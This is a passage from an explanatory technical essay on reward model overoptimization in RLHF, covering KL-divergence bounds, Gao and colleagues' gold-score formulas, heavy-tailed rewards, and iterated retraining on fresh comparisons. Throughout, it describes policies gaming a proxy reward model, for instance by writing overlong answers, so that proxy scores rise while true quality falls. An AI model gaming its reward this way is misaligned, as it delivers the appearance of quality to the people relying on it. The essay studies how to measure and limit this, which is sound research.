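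Bai and colleagues explained the line by considering a small change to the policy, of size ε. The starting policy was never trained to raise the score, so a small change in the right direction raises it in proportion to ε. KL divergence behaves differently. It is zero when the policy hasn't changed and can never be negative, so it starts at its minimum, and near a minimum a smooth curve rises with the square of the change:

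score gain ≈ aε and KL ≈ bε², so score gain ≈ (a/√b) × √KL

They concluded that most of RLHF takes place in this region of small changes. But a policy that has moved 10 nats has changed more than slightly, so the argument explains why the line starts out straight but not why it stays straight for so long.

Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at a given KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a limit of this form:

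score gain ≤ √(2σ² × KL)

The proof requires the starting policy's scores to have sub-Gaussian tails, roughly meaning that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If σ is 1 point, a policy can gain at most 4 points at 8 nats and at most 8 points at 32 nats, whatever algorithm trains it. If the starting policy's scores are exactly normally distributed, the best possible policy reaches this limit at every distance, which may be why the line continues beyond small changes.

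This limit applies to the score that training raises, so reaching it doesn't mean the responses are better. Mroueh also showed that the limit on the true gain is lower if the proxy increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the upper limit with an exact value. For a KL penalty of weight λ, the best possible policy gains

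λ × (KL from the initial policy to the trained one + KL from the trained policy to the initial one)

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. The two formulas agree when scores follow a normal distribution, although the Apple researchers describe their result as disproving the square-root relation. For example, with σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the best policy has a KL divergence of 2 nats in each direction. The exact formula then gives a gain of 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, and the square-root formula gives √(2 × 2) = 2. For other distributions, the square-root limit may be higher than any policy can reach.

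The Apple team used only responses from the initial policy to estimate the best possible gain, then compared it with what real methods achieved on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the estimated best at every KL divergence they tested, while PPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well short. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect.

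If extreme scores are common enough, a small KL divergence doesn't limit the gain. Suppose the probability of a score above t is exp(−√t), which falls much more slowly than in a normal distribution. A policy that produces responses scoring 10,000 1% of the time gains about 100 points, at a KL divergence of about 1 nat. If it produces responses scoring 1,000,000 0.1% of the time instead, it gains about 1,000 points at almost the same KL divergence.

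Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze this failure, known as catastrophic Goodhart, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL divergence does, keeps the gain finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. Common open reward models often don't appear to have heavy tails on familiar prompts, so the researchers had to create them artificially for some experiments. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore probably doesn't explain Anthropic's results, but it is a reason not to treat a low KL divergence as proof that a score is sound.

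### Where the true score peaks

In the simulation, proxy scores kept rising while gold scores rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas described the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score. A larger α makes R rise more steeply, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner. The coefficients depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

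Gao et al. chose these formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

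Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, values invented to show how the proxy and gold scores diverge. For simplicity, the table uses d as the proxy gain, since Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fit proxy scores well. It also includes an imaginary test preference model that shares half of the proxy's error.

| d | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Test gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
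| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 0.00 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. At that point, the proxy gain is twice the gold gain. A developer who stopped at d = 1 because a small gap had appeared between the two would gain only 0.8 points of gold score instead of 1.25.

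The test score keeps rising until d = 5, where the gold gain has fallen back to zero. Best-of-n would need about 24 million responses per prompt to reach even 16 nats, so the lower rows only illustrate the formula.

### What makes the true score fall

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy whose score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, this much gold score:

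variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, each one-point increase in the proxy score raises the gold score by two thirds of a point on average. The gap between the two scores therefore keeps growing as the proxy score rises, even though the gold score never falls.

Gao et al. attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within that data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps, but the proxy still rewards them.

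Anthropic's curves seem to fit this second explanation better. Independent noise should create a gap between the train and test scores from the start of training, but the two agreed closely at first. Bai and colleagues also attributed the gap to unfamiliar responses, specifically to a shortage of high-scoring ones in their data.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) gave the best-of-n formula some theoretical support in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They proved that under light optimization the true gain is approximately A√KL + B × KL, which is the same formula with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A depends on how closely proxy scores track human ratings overall, and B depends mainly on whether the highest-scoring items are as good as that trend implies.

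They tested the formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. For each dataset, they estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain in human ratings on the other 70%. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. But they checked KL divergences only up to 0.1 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats from choosing the better of two responses. At such small divergences, a negative B shows that gains are starting to slow but not that they will eventually reverse.

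### Model size, data and the KL penalty

The simulation supports Anthropic's conclusion that larger preference models are more robust. It isolates the effect of size better because Gao and colleagues changed only the size of the proxy, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

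Small changes in β can have a large effect. Using invented coefficients again, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 20 nats with a gain of 1.8 points. Lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak to about 41 nats and raises the gain to 2.2 points. A larger proxy may help more in the simulation than in practice, because it becomes more like the gold model but not necessarily more like a person.

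More data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't change the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a simplified model in which the highest achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The useful KL divergence therefore grows by only about 0.7 nats each time the data doubles. The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the predicted curve, both for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

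Under this rule, splitting a dataset in half, as Anthropic did, reduces useful optimization by only about 0.7 nats. This suggests Anthropic's train preference models were not much easier to exploit than models trained on all the data would have been. No one has yet tested the rule with human labels or PPO-trained policies.

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but Anthropic's policies of different sizes showed similar patterns when trained against the same preference model. Neither paper found that larger policies were much better at exploiting a reward model.

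In the simulation, a KL penalty let policies reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve their gold score, so the gap between the two scores was wider. The penalty acted much like early stopping, making training settle at a smaller KL divergence. If this holds for Anthropic's setup, a stronger penalty would have delayed the split between the train and test scores without making the preference model more reliable. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

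### Retraining on fresh comparisons

If preference models fail because they weren't trained on responses like the policy's, an obvious remedy is to add such responses to their training data. Bai and colleagues did this and called it iterated online RLHF. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and added those comparisons to the existing data. They then trained new preference models and policies, and repeated the process roughly weekly for about five weeks. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but no red-teaming comparisons.

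RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which could have made the new data repetitive. To counter this, the researchers had crowdworkers interact with several policies at once, including snapshots from different stages of training.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to earlier ones, but those policies also had about 20% more comparison data and better training settings. The equal-data experiment removed both differences, and the policy trained with a mixture of old and new comparisons still beat the one trained with the same number of old comparisons. This shows that fresh comparisons produced a policy people liked more, but it doesn't show that the gap between train and test scores narrowed.

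Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of repeated retraining. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, two rounds add about 1.2 points and four rounds add about 2.5. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. This can't continue forever, and the researchers expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough.

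*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining in a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each of its four rounds collected new preferences on 1,000 instructions. When each round's policy started again from the base policy, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats in the first round, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

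The best results came from training each new proxy on all the preferences collected so far and starting each new policy from the original one. Bai and colleagues had also combined old and new data and restarted their policies. Starting from the previous round's policy worked much worse, because a policy that had already overoptimized rarely recovered. These results fit poorly with the βd log k prediction, which is based on the assumption that each round starts where the last one ended.

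Pooling the data also means that later proxies learn from more comparisons, which would help even if the comparisons weren't fresh. But Wolf and colleagues also trained each proxy on only the latest preferences, which kept the amount of data constant. This still clearly beat a single round, though by less than pooling did, so fresh data and additional data both seem to help.

Fresh comparisons correct a preference model's errors on unfamiliar responses, but not errors in the labels themselves. If crowdworkers keep rewarding links that don't work, each new round trains the preference model to reward them again. Retraining also makes an old test preference model less useful, because it wasn't trained on the kinds of responses that the new policies write. To keep running the split-data test, a developer would need to divide each new batch of comparisons and retrain both preference models.
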